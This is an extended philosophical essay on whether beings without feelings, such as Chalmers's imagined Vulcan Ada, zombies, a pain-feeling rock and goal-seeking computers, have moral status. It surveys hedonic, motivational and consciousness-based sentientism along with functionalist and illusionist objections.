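So the small difference between Ben and Ada does not settle the matter. The argument is more persuasive if we ask why killing Ben would be so wrong. A natural explanation is that he has thoughts, plans and a conscious view of the world, as Ada does. The loss of a few mild pleasures could hardly make killing him so wrong. Ada's defenders still have to explain why her plans matter when a zombie's do not.

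### Can Ada want anything?

Perhaps Ada is impossible. Kant suggested in his lectures on metaphysics that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would understand objects but that nothing would move them. On that view, Ada would know all about glaciers but have no motivation to study them.

Chalmers thinks motivation without feeling is hard to deny, since people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. He also cites evidence that wanting and liking depend on different brain systems, but this evidence gives him limited support. The people who kept pressing a button for cocaine they could not feel did not think it was worth pressing, whereas Ada studies glaciers only because she thinks they are worth understanding. The cocaine users could also feel pleasure at other times, so their case does not show that a being that had never been able to feel could want things.

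Chalmers distinguishes desires that depend on feeling, such as wanting a good dinner because you will enjoy it, from desires that depend on judgment, such as wanting science to advance because you judge that to be important. He calls the first kind "Humean" and the second "Kantian", though he admits that the labels probably misrepresent both philosophers. Ada has only Kantian desires. Chalmers believes these matter morally about as much as Humean ones.

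Some philosophers, including Strawson and Smithies, think that a state must involve feeling to be a desire. Chalmers answers that Ada pursues goals she believes in, which is enough for desire on the usual account. If his critics want to reserve the word "care" for something felt, he will say that Ada values her work rather than that she cares about it.

### Smithies's argument from zombies to Vulcans

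Smithies admits that he feels the force of Chalmers's intuitions, but he doesn't trust them. One reason is that people make mistakes when they imagine Vulcans. If you pictured Ada as satisfied with a page of equations, longing to get back to the ice, or merely reserved, you were still imagining someone with feelings.

He also thinks the trolley cases confuse moral status with *derived moral significance*, the kind he grants a rainforest because of its effects on others. Perhaps Ada has only derived significance. Chalmers replies that we can stipulate that her death would affect nobody else with moral status, and it would still be about as bad. This is a good reply, because people who recoil from killing five Vulcans aren't objecting to the effects on others. But Chalmers is still relying on an intuition about Ada, and the mistakes about Vulcans are reasons to doubt that intuition.

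Smithies's main argument is that anyone who thinks Ada has moral status and a zombie does not must explain what about Ada makes things good or bad for her but not for the zombie.

It can't be her motivation, because her zombie double would be just as determined to finish the research.

He also argues that it can't be the mere fact that she is conscious. He describes the Blob, which drifts along the bottom of the ocean and can't move itself. It sees red things and may even think "That is red", but it doesn't care whether they are there, or whether it goes on existing. Putting something red in front of the Blob would not do it a favour. Smithies says that if an accident were going to leave him permanently comatose, he would not prefer a future with a monotonous tune repeating in his head to one without it.

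He accepts that the Blob's consciousness may be valuable without being good *for* anyone, as G. E. Moore thought a beautiful world with nobody in it would be.

Smithies's explanation of why both the Blob and the zombie lack moral status starts from Peter Railton's *resonance constraint*. According to Railton, something can be good in itself for a person only if they would find it attractive to some degree, at least if they were rational and aware.

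1. Things can go well or badly for a being only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it justifying reasons to act.
2. Attitudes of this kind give a being justifying reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure or displeasure.
3. So things can go well or badly for a being only if it has some disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure.

This excludes zombies, and it excludes Ada for the same reason.

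The second step relies on Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees. His urge gives him no reason to turn them on, and adding a belief, held for no reason, that radios ought to be on wouldn't give him one. If he did have a reason for the belief, that reason would justify what he does, and the belief would only transmit that justification. Smithies thinks pleasure is different because being pleased by the thought of a cold beer gives you some reason to get one, even if you're pleased for no further reason.

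Chalmers answers that Ada is not much like the man with the radios, since she acts on a judgement about what is important. He also thinks Smithies's argument would prove too much, since mathematical beliefs need justification too and nobody concludes that they can't justify anything. Perhaps some mathematical beliefs need no further support, rest on intuition, or are justified by how well they fit together, and the same may be true of judgements of value.

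The remaining difficulty, as I see it, is that if Ada sees a child slip into a crevasse, she has a reason to throw a rope, even though she will feel nothing whether the child lives or dies.

But that reason comes from the child. Smithies allows that morality may give people reasons unconnected with their desires, so he can accept this one and still deny that the rescue is good for Ada. Chalmers has shown that Vulcans can have reasons to act, but not that they gain anything by acting on them.

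Even if nothing is good or bad for Ada, she could still have moral status unless only welfare subjects have it. Smithies assumes that only welfare subjects do, and says that anyone who disagrees can read his argument as being about welfare. Mogensen disagrees, so he could accept the whole argument about welfare and still say that killing Ada wrongs her, because she has decided to go on living and finish her work. She is a better example for him than the motivated computer, since nobody can object that she isn't conscious.

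### Is any experience enough?

Chalmers is less sure about the Blob than about Ada. He is reasonably confident that conscious thought and the experience of acting are each enough for moral status, but only somewhat inclined to say the same of bare sensation. He tentatively proposes that any experience gives a being partial moral status and that conscious thought gives it full status. Ada would then matter as much as we do, and a blob that sensed only light would matter a little. He recognises that if many animals turn out to think consciously, he may need to add further conditions for full status.

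He is reluctant to accept the resonance constraint because he thinks consciousness can be good for a being that has no attitude to it. He adds that a sufficiently rational blob would probably find its experience attractive. This reply is weak because a blob that could reflect on its experience and find it attractive would be a very different creature from the original.

In *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (2024), Joshua Shepherd looks for a better explanation of why Ada would matter and a simple blob would not. The greater richness of her experience doesn't seem to explain it. If a single sensation of slight brightness is worth nothing, it is hard to see why adding colours, sounds and textures, each also worth nothing, would eventually produce something valuable. Shepherd imagines laboratory-grown brain tissue that has vivid and varied visual experiences but no interest in any of them. He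 doubts that these experiences would make it a welfare subject, even if they were beautiful.

The best explanation Shepherd can find is that consciousness gives us *acquaintance*, or direct contact, with things. If Ada is in direct contact with something valuable, that contact may be valuable too. But many philosophers think people are acquainted only with their own experiences, and few of Ada's seem valuable in themselves. Shepherd suggests that the loss of self in deep meditation or the experience of performing an action perfectly might be valuable in this way, but these are too rare to explain why a Vulcan would matter as much as a human.

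### A life at zero

Suppose a surgeon could make Ada able to feel good or bad. In the blog post *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), Richard Yetter Chappell argues that we would have a strong reason to help her have the operation, out of concern for her. He agrees with Smithies that nothing in a Vulcan's life is good or bad for it in itself, but he thinks this leaves its welfare at zero, whereas a zombie has no welfare at all. The person who enjoyed breakfast after the operation would still be Ada, with her memories and character. Giving experience to a zombie would be more like creating somebody new.

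*Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (van der Deijl, 2025) presents a similar choice. You can either install a module that will make an unconscious robot conscious and mostly happy, or treat someone who is already conscious but whose experience contains nothing good or bad. Van der Deijl thinks it would be unfair to pass over the conscious being. He concludes that a being has moral status because it has a *level* of welfare, even if that level is zero, and that all and only conscious beings have a welfare level.

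This is meant to improve on two better-known explanations. One is that conscious beings matter because their consciousness is valuable to them. Van der Deijl objects by imagining a person, Peaks, whose wonderful and horrendous experiences exactly cancel out. Consciousness therefore has no net value to Peaks, who obviously still matters.

The other explanation is that conscious beings matter because they have the *capacity* for welfare. Van der Deijl describes El, who has to stay awake during surgery. A drug would block all pleasant and unpleasant experience, but it sometimes causes lasting damage. Her doctors could instead remove the parts of her brain that produce such experience and put them back afterwards. The operation would feel the same to her either way. Yet if the capacity for welfare depends on having those parts, El would keep her moral status if she took the drug but lose it if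 those parts were removed.

If El still has the capacity because her doctors can restore it, then a frozen embryo has it too, and so does a machine that engineers might one day make conscious, although neither is conscious now.

El is a problem for Smithies too, because hedonic sentientism refers to a capacity. He could reply that she matters because of how her life went before the operation and will go after it. That reply does not work for Constanze, another of van der Deijl's characters, if a medical condition has kept her welfare at zero since birth. If there were a cure, we would still seem to owe it to her.

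These examples are persuasive, but they support less than Chalmers believes. They give us a reason to make a Vulcan able to feel. If no cure exists, Ada's welfare will stay at zero for life, and killing her will not deprive her of anything good. Van der Deijl claims only that beings like her have some moral status, which need not include a right to life. We would have to appeal to something else, such as her plans or autonomy, to explain why killing Ada would be as bad as killing a human.

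Chalmers doubts that this question matters much for animals, because feelings such as pain are probably among the oldest kinds of experience. He thinks it could matter a great deal for AI systems, which seem closer to perceiving and thinking than to feeling. If the first conscious machines lack pleasure and pain, hedonic sentientists will say we can treat them as tools, and might recommend building such machines to avoid harming anyone. Chalmers thinks this could be a moral catastrophe.

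### Roelofs's middle position

Luke Roelofs thinks Chalmers grants moral status to too many beings and hedonic sentientists probably grant it to too few. Roelofs's alternative, motivational sentientism, holds that moral status requires experiences that present a being with reasons for action. Roelofs argues, roughly, that a being with moral status must have interests, that those interests must be able to motivate it, and that only conscious motivation counts. When an experience makes a prospect seem attractive or an action seem called for, the being has a reason from its own point of view. We can then adopt that reason on its behalf, and the being could sincerely ask us to.

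This explains why sensation alone would not be enough for a being to matter. Shelly Kagan imagines a creature whose only experience is an occasional sensation of blue. If the blue neither attracts nor repels it, the creature has no reason of its own that we could act on.

Roelofs has another motive for avoiding the wider view. On the Sentientism podcast, Roelofs defends *panpsychism*, the theory that everything physical has some form of consciousness, however simple. Combined with consciousness sentientism, panpsychism would give moral status to everything physical, including gravel. In *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, Roelofs and Kuske (2024) suggest that panpsychism probably has significant implications for ethics, but not the most radical ones that people have drawn from it.

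Roelofs objects to the narrower view because Vulcans seem to be agents like us. Ada values things from a conscious perspective, and she could ask for our help or offer us hers. But Roelofs leaves open which experiences can present reasons. Ada has moral status if a judgement that glaciers are important can present a reason, but if only feelings can, she has none and Roelofs agrees with Smithies about her.

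Chalmers finds this much more plausible than hedonic sentientism, but still too narrow. He imagines a *pure thinker*, which consciously thinks about mathematics and has no sensations, feelings or motivation. He believes killing one would be a very serious wrong. Roelofs could answer that a pure thinker must at least want to think, and Chalmers concedes that a thinker without even this desire may be impossible. He then suggests a being that only perceives, but is not sure it would have more than partial moral status.

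Shepherd asks instead why the motivation has to be conscious. Roelofs says empathy with zombies is a mistake, because zombies claim to feel things they do not feel. But suppose Ada's zombie double says only that its research is important and asks for time to finish it, making no claims about experience. Shepherd finds no good reason to think we would owe empathy to Ada but not to her double.

Jonathan Birch has suggested that consciously registering whether her goals are succeeding raises Ada's moral status. Shepherd is not convinced, because consciously registering a fact, such as that the sun is setting, usually has no value, and a zombie can register its failures without consciousness. Birch could say that goals and conscious registration matter only in combination, but Shepherd finds this implausible too.

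Roelofs can at least say that nothing ever *seems* to the zombie to be worth doing, because "motivation" here means something subjective and not just a tendency to act. This makes the view consistent, but it does not explain why the subjective part is what matters, which is what Shepherd wanted to know.

Smithies and Shepherd both think it is hard to hold that Vulcans matter but zombies don't. Smithies concludes that neither matters. Shepherd is tempted to say that both do, on the grounds that a sophisticated agent deserves the chance to carry out its plans. But he is also drawn to the idea that a Vulcan is only an interesting machine, and he thinks a reasonable person could accept any of the main views.

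### Back to the rock

The feeling rock can have moral status on Roelofs's view even though it never acts, because an experience can be motivating without causing movement, as long as it presents its subject with a reason. The rock therefore has moral status if its pain seems to it to call for relief. It might not even need a desire, if a pain can appear worth ending to someone who does not want it to end, as Shaver's Sidgwick would allow. The rock lacks moral status only if its pain feels bad but does not seem to it to call for relief.

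Smithies doesn't need to ask how the pain presents itself. He frames his version of the resonance constraint in terms of justifying reasons partly because a primitive creature with no capacity for motivation might still feel displeasure, which could be bad for it. He mentions David Lewis's example of a madman whose pain does not move him to relieve it. The madman's pain is surely still bad for him. Likewise, the rock's displeasure would justify ending its pain even if the rock was not at all moved to end it.

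| View | Ada | A blob that only senses light | A rock whose pain seems to call for relief | A rock whose pain feels bad but seems to call for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic sentientism | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Motivational sentientism | Yes, if judgements can present reasons | No | Yes | No |
| Consciousness sentientism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three views exclude the motivated computer because they agree that moral status requires consciousness, but they disagree about whether it also requires motivation. If a stranger could end the second rock's pain by pressing a button, Smithies and Chalmers would both see a reason to press it for the rock's sake. Roelofs would see no such reason, unless a pain that feels bad always seems to call for relief.

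## Does the distinction survive if feelings are brain functions, or if consciousness is an illusion?

Pressing the stranger's button helps the rock only if the rock is in pain. Many philosophers and scientists think it couldn't be, because pain is a brain function and nothing in a rock performs it. Some of them also think that a computer with a rich enough set of goals would already have feelings. If both views are right, a rock that feels pain and a computer that has such goals but no feelings are both impossible, and nobody has to choose between them.

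### Pain as a job

According to functionalism, a mental state's causes, effects and links to other states determine what kind of state it is. Similarly, a device is a mousetrap because it catches mice, whether it is made of wood, wire or glue.

The crudest version of functionalism defines pain as whatever state results from damage and makes a creature avoid damage. By this definition, a rock can't be in pain, because it avoids nothing. A computer that registers damage, drops its other work and protects itself is in pain, even if its designers deny it, and so is a car that brakes when its bumper touches a wall. Functionalists who don't accept that the car is in pain have to be more selective about which functions count, and their choice affects what they can say about Ruth.

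In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, Tomasik holds that internal processing matters to whether something suffers. He imagines a robot that does no thinking and looks up every response in a gigantic table, which lists what to do for each possible history and situation. If you insult the robot, it cries, but Tomasik thinks you haven't made it suffer, because the processing that normally comes between an insult and tears never took place. On his view, then, behaviour alone isn't enough for suffering. A functionalist who agrees can also ask whether suffering requires the behaviour at all.

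Perhaps unpleasantness is a kind of evaluation, like the one the emotional centre makes in Tomasik's flipped mind. Part of Ruth's brain evaluates her condition as terrible, and this lowers her mood, holds her attention, shapes her memories and leads her to judge that something is wrong. If a surgeon disconnected this part from whatever produces her urge to get away, the evaluation could keep all its other effects while Ruth wanted nothing. A functionalist who holds this view can say she would still be in pain.

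But Ruth's story also takes away her memory and thoughts. If something in her brain still registers −8 but no other part of her responds to it, it is hard to say why −8 is a bad score rather than a good one, or a reading of her temperature. Tomasik describes a video-game character that runs away when someone shoots it. A perverse observer could claim that the character loves bullets and runs away to savour them one at a time. That interpretation is strained because the program contains nothing about savouring and lowers the character's reward when a bullet hits. A stone has no program and doesn't run away, so nothing about it would make "agony" a better description than "bliss".

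David Lewis allowed for pain without avoidance in another way. He imagined a madman whose pain does not move him to relieve it. Lewis thought the madman is still in pain because he is in the state that normally makes humans avoid damage, much as a broken mousetrap is still a mousetrap because of what mousetraps normally do. On this view Ruth could be in pain, but a stone could not, because it has no human brain state and does not belong to a kind of creature in which any state it has normally leads to avoiding damage.

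| What makes a state pain | Could Ruth be in pain without wanting it to stop? | Could a stone be in pain? | Is a goal-seeking computer ever in pain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage produces it and it drives avoidance | No | No | Yes, if it avoids damage |
| It marks the creature's condition as bad, and attention, memory or judgement responds | Yes, while something still responds | No | Only if it evaluates its condition in this way |
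| It normally drives avoidance in creatures of that kind | Yes | No | Only if it has a state that normally does this in machines of its kind |

One argument against functionalism is that it implies far too many things have feelings, including ordinary rocks. Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical system realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Roughly, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. We can label these states so that they match the steps of any program, including one that describes Ruth's brain in agony. Functionalists would then have to say that the rock has her agony and every other feeling too.

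Tomasik answers that an interpretation should count in proportion to how natural it is. Putnam's rock can be described as in agony only because of the labels, so its agony would count for almost nothing. Other functionalists add that a real program also determines what would happen if the inputs were different, which the labels on a warming rock do not. These replies are enough to answer the rock example. Tomasik's has a drawback, though, because he accepts that whether a system is happy depends partly on how we interpret it, and few people in Ruth's position would agree that their agony was open to interpretation.

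If functionalism is true, a zombie is also impossible, because anything that functions exactly like a human feels what a human feels. A computer could still try to prove a theorem without feeling anything, as long as it lacked the functions that make up feeling. It would then be like a more capable thermostat, and anyone who thinks its goals matter morally would have to explain why they matter more than a thermostat's.

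So functionalists should reject the step in the argument that moves Ruth's experience into an inert rock. They can keep the step before it, in which she has a working brain, feels awful and doesn't want the feeling to stop. A hedonist who can't use the rock example can make nearly the same argument with this version of Ruth.

### An animal that enjoyed drowning

T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without affecting it. William James thought the way pleasure and pain match our needs is evidence against this view. As he points out in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), burns, hunger and suffocation feel bad, while eating when hungry and resting when tired feel good. Herbert Spencer had explained the match by natural selection. An animal that enjoyed suffocating, and put its head under water because of that enjoyment, would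 die within four or five minutes.

James saw that this explanation works only if feelings influence behaviour. If they have no effects, natural selection can't favour animals with suitable feelings. Animals could find burning delightful and breathing agonising, and still behave exactly as they do now. It would then be an enormous coincidence that their actual feelings are suitable.

There are exceptions, such as drunkenness, which many people enjoy even though it is harmful. James replies that the exceptions involve things that are not vital or that most of our ancestors rarely met. He quotes the physiologist Adolf Fick's remark that if rivers ran with alcohol, we would by now either hate it or be able to drink it safely.

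This is a strong argument against the view that no feeling ever does anything. It bears much less on the rock, which did not evolve. If feelings arose because they helped animals survive, we have no reason to expect them in stones, but if a stone did have a feeling, that feeling could still be bad.

Imagine an animal for which every mouthful of food is torture. Torture gives it an overwhelming drive to take another bite. It feels bliss whenever it sees a predator, and bliss makes it flee. This animal would survive as well as any other. Natural selection can explain why animals eat, and why eating comes with whatever feeling makes them eat. But it can't explain why that feeling is pleasant, unless pleasant feelings by their nature tend to attract.

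James took this for granted. If he was right, that gives some support to Pallies's claim that pain and aversion are necessarily connected. A felt-quality theorist who thinks pain could have been connected to attraction instead has to say that we were lucky. She might reply that the laws of nature had to be one way or another, but the match between feelings and needs would still be just as surprising.

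Anyone persuaded by James's argument should be less confident that Ruth's agony could survive the loss of every desire about it. But the argument only identifies a tendency, which can have exceptions. It also gives no reason to think that a pain without effects would be harmless. A gazelle in a lion's jaws gains nothing from its pain, but the pain is still awful. The example is imperfect, because the gazelle still wants to escape. James's argument therefore casts some doubt on whether the rock's pain is possible, but it doesn't challenge the claim that such pain would matter.

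### How would anyone find out?

The stranger with the button knew which rock was in pain because that was a premise of the story. We could never know this about a real rock, because a rock in pain would behave just like a rock that feels nothing.

If a rock felt pain, that pain could still matter even if nobody could ever detect it. Suppose that forty thousand years ago a woman fell down a cave shaft and died in agony, and that floods have since washed away every trace of her. Nobody will ever know, but it was still terrible for her. Someone might object that a passer-by could have heard her, whereas nobody could ever detect what the rock feels. But the possibility of being heard isn't what made her agony bad.

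A more reasonable objection is that feelings can't guide us if we can't detect them. Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, lists John Danaher, David Gunkel and Henry Shevlin among those who object to basing moral status on sentience because we can't tell who has it. Desires look easier to detect. If a computer keeps finding new ways to reach the same result, we have some evidence that this is its goal. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain’t All That*, says one advantage of basing moral concern on functions is that we could avoid the difficulty of finding out which machines have experience. That is an advantage, but ease of detection doesn't show what matters morally, since a hospital can measure its patients' weight more easily than their pain.

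Levy also thinks that brain scans could one day tell us what people are experiencing, even if we never understand why brains produce experience. Scans would only need to match experiences reliably. To find such a match, though, researchers have to ask people what they feel. They could then cautiously apply it to people who can't speak but have similar brains, such as patients with akinetic mutism, though not to a stone, which has no brain.

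Some writers deal with uncertainty about what animals feel by taking precautions or by multiplying the harm by its probability. Neither method gives guidance about rocks. Suppose there is one chance in a billion that a particular boulder is in agony. We have no reason to think bliss any less likely. Smashing the boulder might end an agony, end a bliss, or turn one agonised boulder into two. Even someone who thinks relieving agony is more urgent than preserving bliss wouldn't know whether to smash it.

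Our ignorance doesn't undermine any of the argument's premises, but it leaves the argument with almost no direct use. We can't use it to decide how to treat a quarry. It may still matter in hospitals, because a doctor who accepts it won't treat a patient's lack of any urge to escape as proof that the patient feels no pain.

### Can ethics do without experience?

The objections so far have assumed that Ruth, at least, has experiences. In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer argues that phenomenal consciousness probably doesn't have the special importance most people give it, even in her.

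Kammerer starts from materialism, the view that the mind consists entirely of ordinary physical processes. But to the person feeling it, pain seems to be a simple quality that we know directly and that no description of nerve cells could capture. If materialism is true, this appearance must be at least partly wrong. *Strong illusionists* conclude that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. *Weak illusionists* think it exists but is quite different from how it seems. Kammerer thinks materialists have to accept one of these views.

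Strong illusionists accept that Ruth groans, is distracted and begs for help. They think she has *quasi-phenomenal* states, real brain states that she mistakes for phenomenal ones when she looks inward. But if nothing has ever had a phenomenal feel, such a feel can't be what makes her agony bad. *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019) says that illusionists must either accept a link between phenomenal feel and value, and perhaps revise their ethics, or reject it. If they reject it, they need another account of why her agony was bad.

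They could say that her pain included a thwarted desire, as the desire theory of pleasure suggests, so motivation is what matters. Or they could say that her brain was evaluating her condition as terrible, and that this evaluation was bad for her even if it produced no desire. Illusionism gives no reason to prefer either answer. "Liking" and "wanting" seem to depend on different processes in a rat's brain, and this would be true even if neither process had ever had a phenomenal feel. The disagreement about feeling and motivation would therefore continue as a disagreement about which brain processes matter.

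Kammerer has two arguments that apply if weak illusionism is true, one about the meaning of our words and the other about our evidence. The first is his argument from *indeterminacy*. Introspection describes experience wrongly, so he thinks the word "experience" must refer to whatever brain process introspection is responding to. Suppose this process is *global broadcasting*, in which the brain makes a piece of information available to many of its systems at once. In humans, broadcasting involves a cortex and feeds into language. A bird might broadcast information without a cortex like ours, and a machine might do so without any cells.

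The bird and the machine have something like the human process, but Kammerer thinks there is often no fact about whether it is similar enough to count as experience. In those cases, we would have to decide how to use the word. But whether a bird's pain is important surely can't depend on a decision about a word. If experience made all the difference to moral status, there would have to be a fact about which beings had it.

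This affects the motivated computer more than the rock. A rock broadcasts nothing, so on this view it definitely has no experience. A sophisticated computer might be an unclear case, and then the claim that it wants things without feeling anything would be neither true nor false.

Kammerer's argument from *justification* challenges Rachels and Rawlette's idea that we learn that pain is bad by feeling it. If introspection misleads us about the nature of pain, it is poor evidence about pain's value. Without this evidence, our belief that experience has special value would be just another moral conviction. Such convictions can be mistaken. Most ancient Greeks saw nothing wrong with slavery, and Kant was certain that masturbation was very bad. Carlsmith questioned only the step from feeling to value, whereas Kammerer also doubts that we are right about the feeling itself.

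Kammerer also complains that people treat sentience as a magic bullet. They agree that it decides who matters but disagree about what it is and who has it, much as people once agreed that they had to obey God but not about what God wanted. He thinks ethics can survive without sentience, although some of our moral views would have to change. But he warns against looking for another property that would divide creatures into those that matter and those that don't. Someone who simply replaced sentience with desire as the dividing line would be ignoring that warning.

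### Dung's defence

Dung thinks materialists can still believe that experience is important. He responds to the argument from indeterminacy by saying that our beliefs about experience might be accurate enough to identify a single process. People once knew water only as a clear liquid that freezes at a certain temperature, and this was enough for the word "water" to pick out H₂O. Similarly, we believe that someone who reports seeing an object is usually conscious of it, and that a mind that merely looked up its answers would not be conscious. Beliefs like these might together fit only one kind of process.

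There would still be borderline cases, but Dung doesn't think they should worry us. Suppose you ought to give ten dollars a month to charity, but not a million. One extra cent can't plausibly turn a clear duty into a clear absence of duty, so for some amounts there may be no fact about whether you ought to give that much. He adds that every rival theory has the same difficulty, because if materialism is true, having preferences or being rational also depends on physical processes that come in degrees.

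The point about rivals is good, and it applies to anyone who hopes to escape the problem by basing moral concern on desire instead. The comparison with water is less convincing. The beliefs Dung mentions help with people and lookup tables, which we already knew how to classify, but they don't tell us whether a bird's brain is close enough to ours. He also suggests that our concept of experience rules out widespread indeterminacy, but a concept can include a sharp boundary that doesn't exist in nature. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, admits that he overlooked some of the materialist views Dung appeals to, but still thinks widespread indeterminacy is likely.

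Dung does better on justification. Introspection may be wrong to suggest that pain is not physical, but it is usually right about whether you are in pain. Dung points out that the judgement "this is bad" amounts to "whatever this is, it is really bad". It involves no claim about what pain is made of, so it could be true even if pain turned out to be a pattern of activity in nerve cells.

Kammerer replies that Dung defends a weaker claim than the one Kammerer attacked. Dung argues that experience sometimes contributes to value or moral status, whereas Kammerer denies that it makes a *distinctive* contribution, one that similar states without experience would not make. Kammerer compares this to sexism. A man has rights partly because he is a human male, but being male makes no distinctive contribution, because a woman has the same rights.

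The reply shows a limit of introspection. You might learn that a pain is bad by attending to it, but you can't learn that way that a very similar unconscious state would be less bad, because you have never had an unconscious state to attend to.

The argument about Ruth doesn't depend on that comparison. Its first premise is that her agony warrants concern at least partly because of how it feels, and Dung has given weak illusionists a good reason to keep believing this. Strong illusionists have to reject the premise as it stands. They could replace "how it feels" with some process in Ruth's brain, but the premise would then cover only beings with that kind of process, which the rock lacks. A hedonist who says that the motivated computer doesn't matter has a bigger problem. Her claim that experience makes all the difference does depend on the comparison, and Kammerer has given her a reason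 to doubt that claim.

### A bee sting without a feel

Carruthers thinks phenomenal consciousness exists, so he is not an illusionist, but in *Suffering without Subjectivity* he argues that it isn't what makes suffering awful. This argument differs from the one he made with Phenumb, and it concerns pain and grief rather than bare frustration.

Carruthers's argument relies on the *higher-order theory* of consciousness that made him doubt that cats, dogs and sheep have experiences. Suppose a monkey picks a fruit because it sees that the fruit is red. Its perception represents the colour and guides its hand. A human's perception does this too, but humans can also think about their own perceptions. According to Carruthers, this gives the human perception a second layer of content, so that it represents both *red* and *seeming red*. On his theory, the second layer gives an experience its feel,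 so the perceptions of a monkey that couldn't think about its own mind would have no feel.

Carruthers treats pain as the perception of a quality in part of the body. Part of his evidence comes from a man who felt his missing hand clenched so tightly that the nails dug into the palm. The man put his good hand, also clenched, into a box with a mirror that showed its reflection where the missing hand should have been. When he opened the good hand, he saw and felt both hands open, and the pain went away. The brain seems to construct pain from whatever information it has, as it does with other perceptions.

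Suppose a bee stings you between the toes. You point at your foot and say that you want *that* to go away. You hate the quality you perceive in your foot, and you can hate it without thinking about your perception of it. An animal that couldn't think about its own mind could perceive the same quality and hate it just as much. By this, Carruthers means that the animal very much wants the pain to stop, not just that it pulls its foot away. He concludes that sympathy for its suffering would be appropriate, even though the suffering would have no phenomenal feel.

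Carruthers extends this to grief and disappointment. When someone you love misses her flight, your stomach sinks and your chest tightens. You perceive these changes and dislike them. A chimpanzee might do the same without being able to think about its perceptions. Carruthers suspects that such feelings became unpleasant in themselves only in animals that rehearse actions in their heads. One chimpanzee knew where some food was but dug elsewhere until a dominant animal pushed her aside and took over the spot. She then went back and ate the food, which suggests she had worked out beforehand what would happen.

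The paper also gives Carruthers a better answer to his old case of Penelope, now called Mary, who rubs her injured legs while denying that anything hurts. Either she rubs them by something like a reflex, in which case she isn't in pain in the relevant sense, or she badly wants the pain to stop but that desire can't affect what she says, so her denials shouldn't reassure anyone.

If Carruthers is right about consciousness, a dog with a broken leg may have no phenomenal feelings, and hedonists who care only about phenomenal feel would then have to ignore the dog. Most of them would sooner reject his theory, and Michael Tye offers a respectable alternative. Tye thinks a perception of pain is phenomenally conscious if it is available for forming beliefs and making decisions. On Tye's view, an animal that perceives an awful quality in its foot and desperately wants it gone is having an ordinary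 felt pain, so Carruthers has not described a case of suffering without feeling. Carruthers claims to have shown only that such suffering is possible.

Carruthers's view weakens the argument about the rock more than Kammerer's does. Ruth lost her thoughts as she turned into a rock, and on a higher-order theory her pain would have stopped feeling like anything once she could no longer think about it. Even if the rock perceived the quality that you perceive in your foot, it wouldn't suffer in Carruthers's sense, because it wouldn't want the quality to go away. But some motivated computers wouldn't suffer in this sense either. If a computer wants to prove a theorem but perceives nothing hateful, its defenders would have to fall back on Carruthers's earlier, thinner idea of a thwarted desire.

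### Levy and the mantis shrimp

Levy worries that he may matter less than a kitten. He insists that he is not a zombie and that his pains can be intense, but his other experiences seem to him neither rich nor vivid. When he finds a John Coltrane solo uplifting, the feel of the experience doesn't seem to be the reason. He asks whether it would be less wrong to kill him than to kill you if a being's importance depended on the richness of its experience.

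The joke leads to a difficulty for philosophers who say that phenomenal consciousness makes a being inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice it for a greater good. If any amount of experience is enough, then mice are inviolable, and it would be wrong to set traps to protect a grain store even if many people depended on the grain. If richer experience gives a being higher status, humans might not have the highest. A mantis shrimp has between 12 and 16 kinds of light-sensitive cell in its eyes, compared with our 3, and for all anyone knows its visual experience is richer than ours.

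Levy suggests that much of the moral importance credited to phenomenal consciousness could belong to *access consciousness* instead. Information is access conscious when it is available to the whole person, for example in reasoning and speech. Levy's thoughts about giraffes are private whether or not they feel like anything. So if we deserve respect because nobody else can have our experiences, as some philosophers say, we would deserve it for such thoughts too. Levy also imagines Donald, whose phenomenal consciousness comes and goes while he makes a series of racist remarks, all of which he stands by. It would be absurd to blame Donald only for the remarks he made while phenomenally conscious.

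Levy is also suspicious of Kriegel's confidence that nobody would want a zombie's fame and success for their own sake. For the Greeks of Homer's time, glory was arguably the greatest good, worth more than life. They might have accepted God's offer at once. Our reluctance may reflect our own culture rather than the value of consciousness.

These are good reasons to doubt that only phenomenal consciousness can earn a being respect, but they give no reason to doubt that agony is bad because of how it feels, and Levy doesn't claim they do. He says that pain seems bad at least in large part because of how it seems, and he allows that phenomenal consciousness may be enough to give a being moral value. Levy (2020) similarly argues in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious* that experience is not *necessary* for moral standing, because mental states that may have no feel can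 account for much of that standing. Levy's doubts don't undermine the argument about the rock, which needs only the claim that a bad enough feeling is sufficient for concern.

Theories that equate consciousness with access to information give some support to moral concern for a motivated computer, but not as much as its defenders might hope. A computer could make every line of an unfinished proof available to all its systems and still have no preference about whether anyone finished it. If proving the theorem matters for its own sake, something other than access has to explain why.
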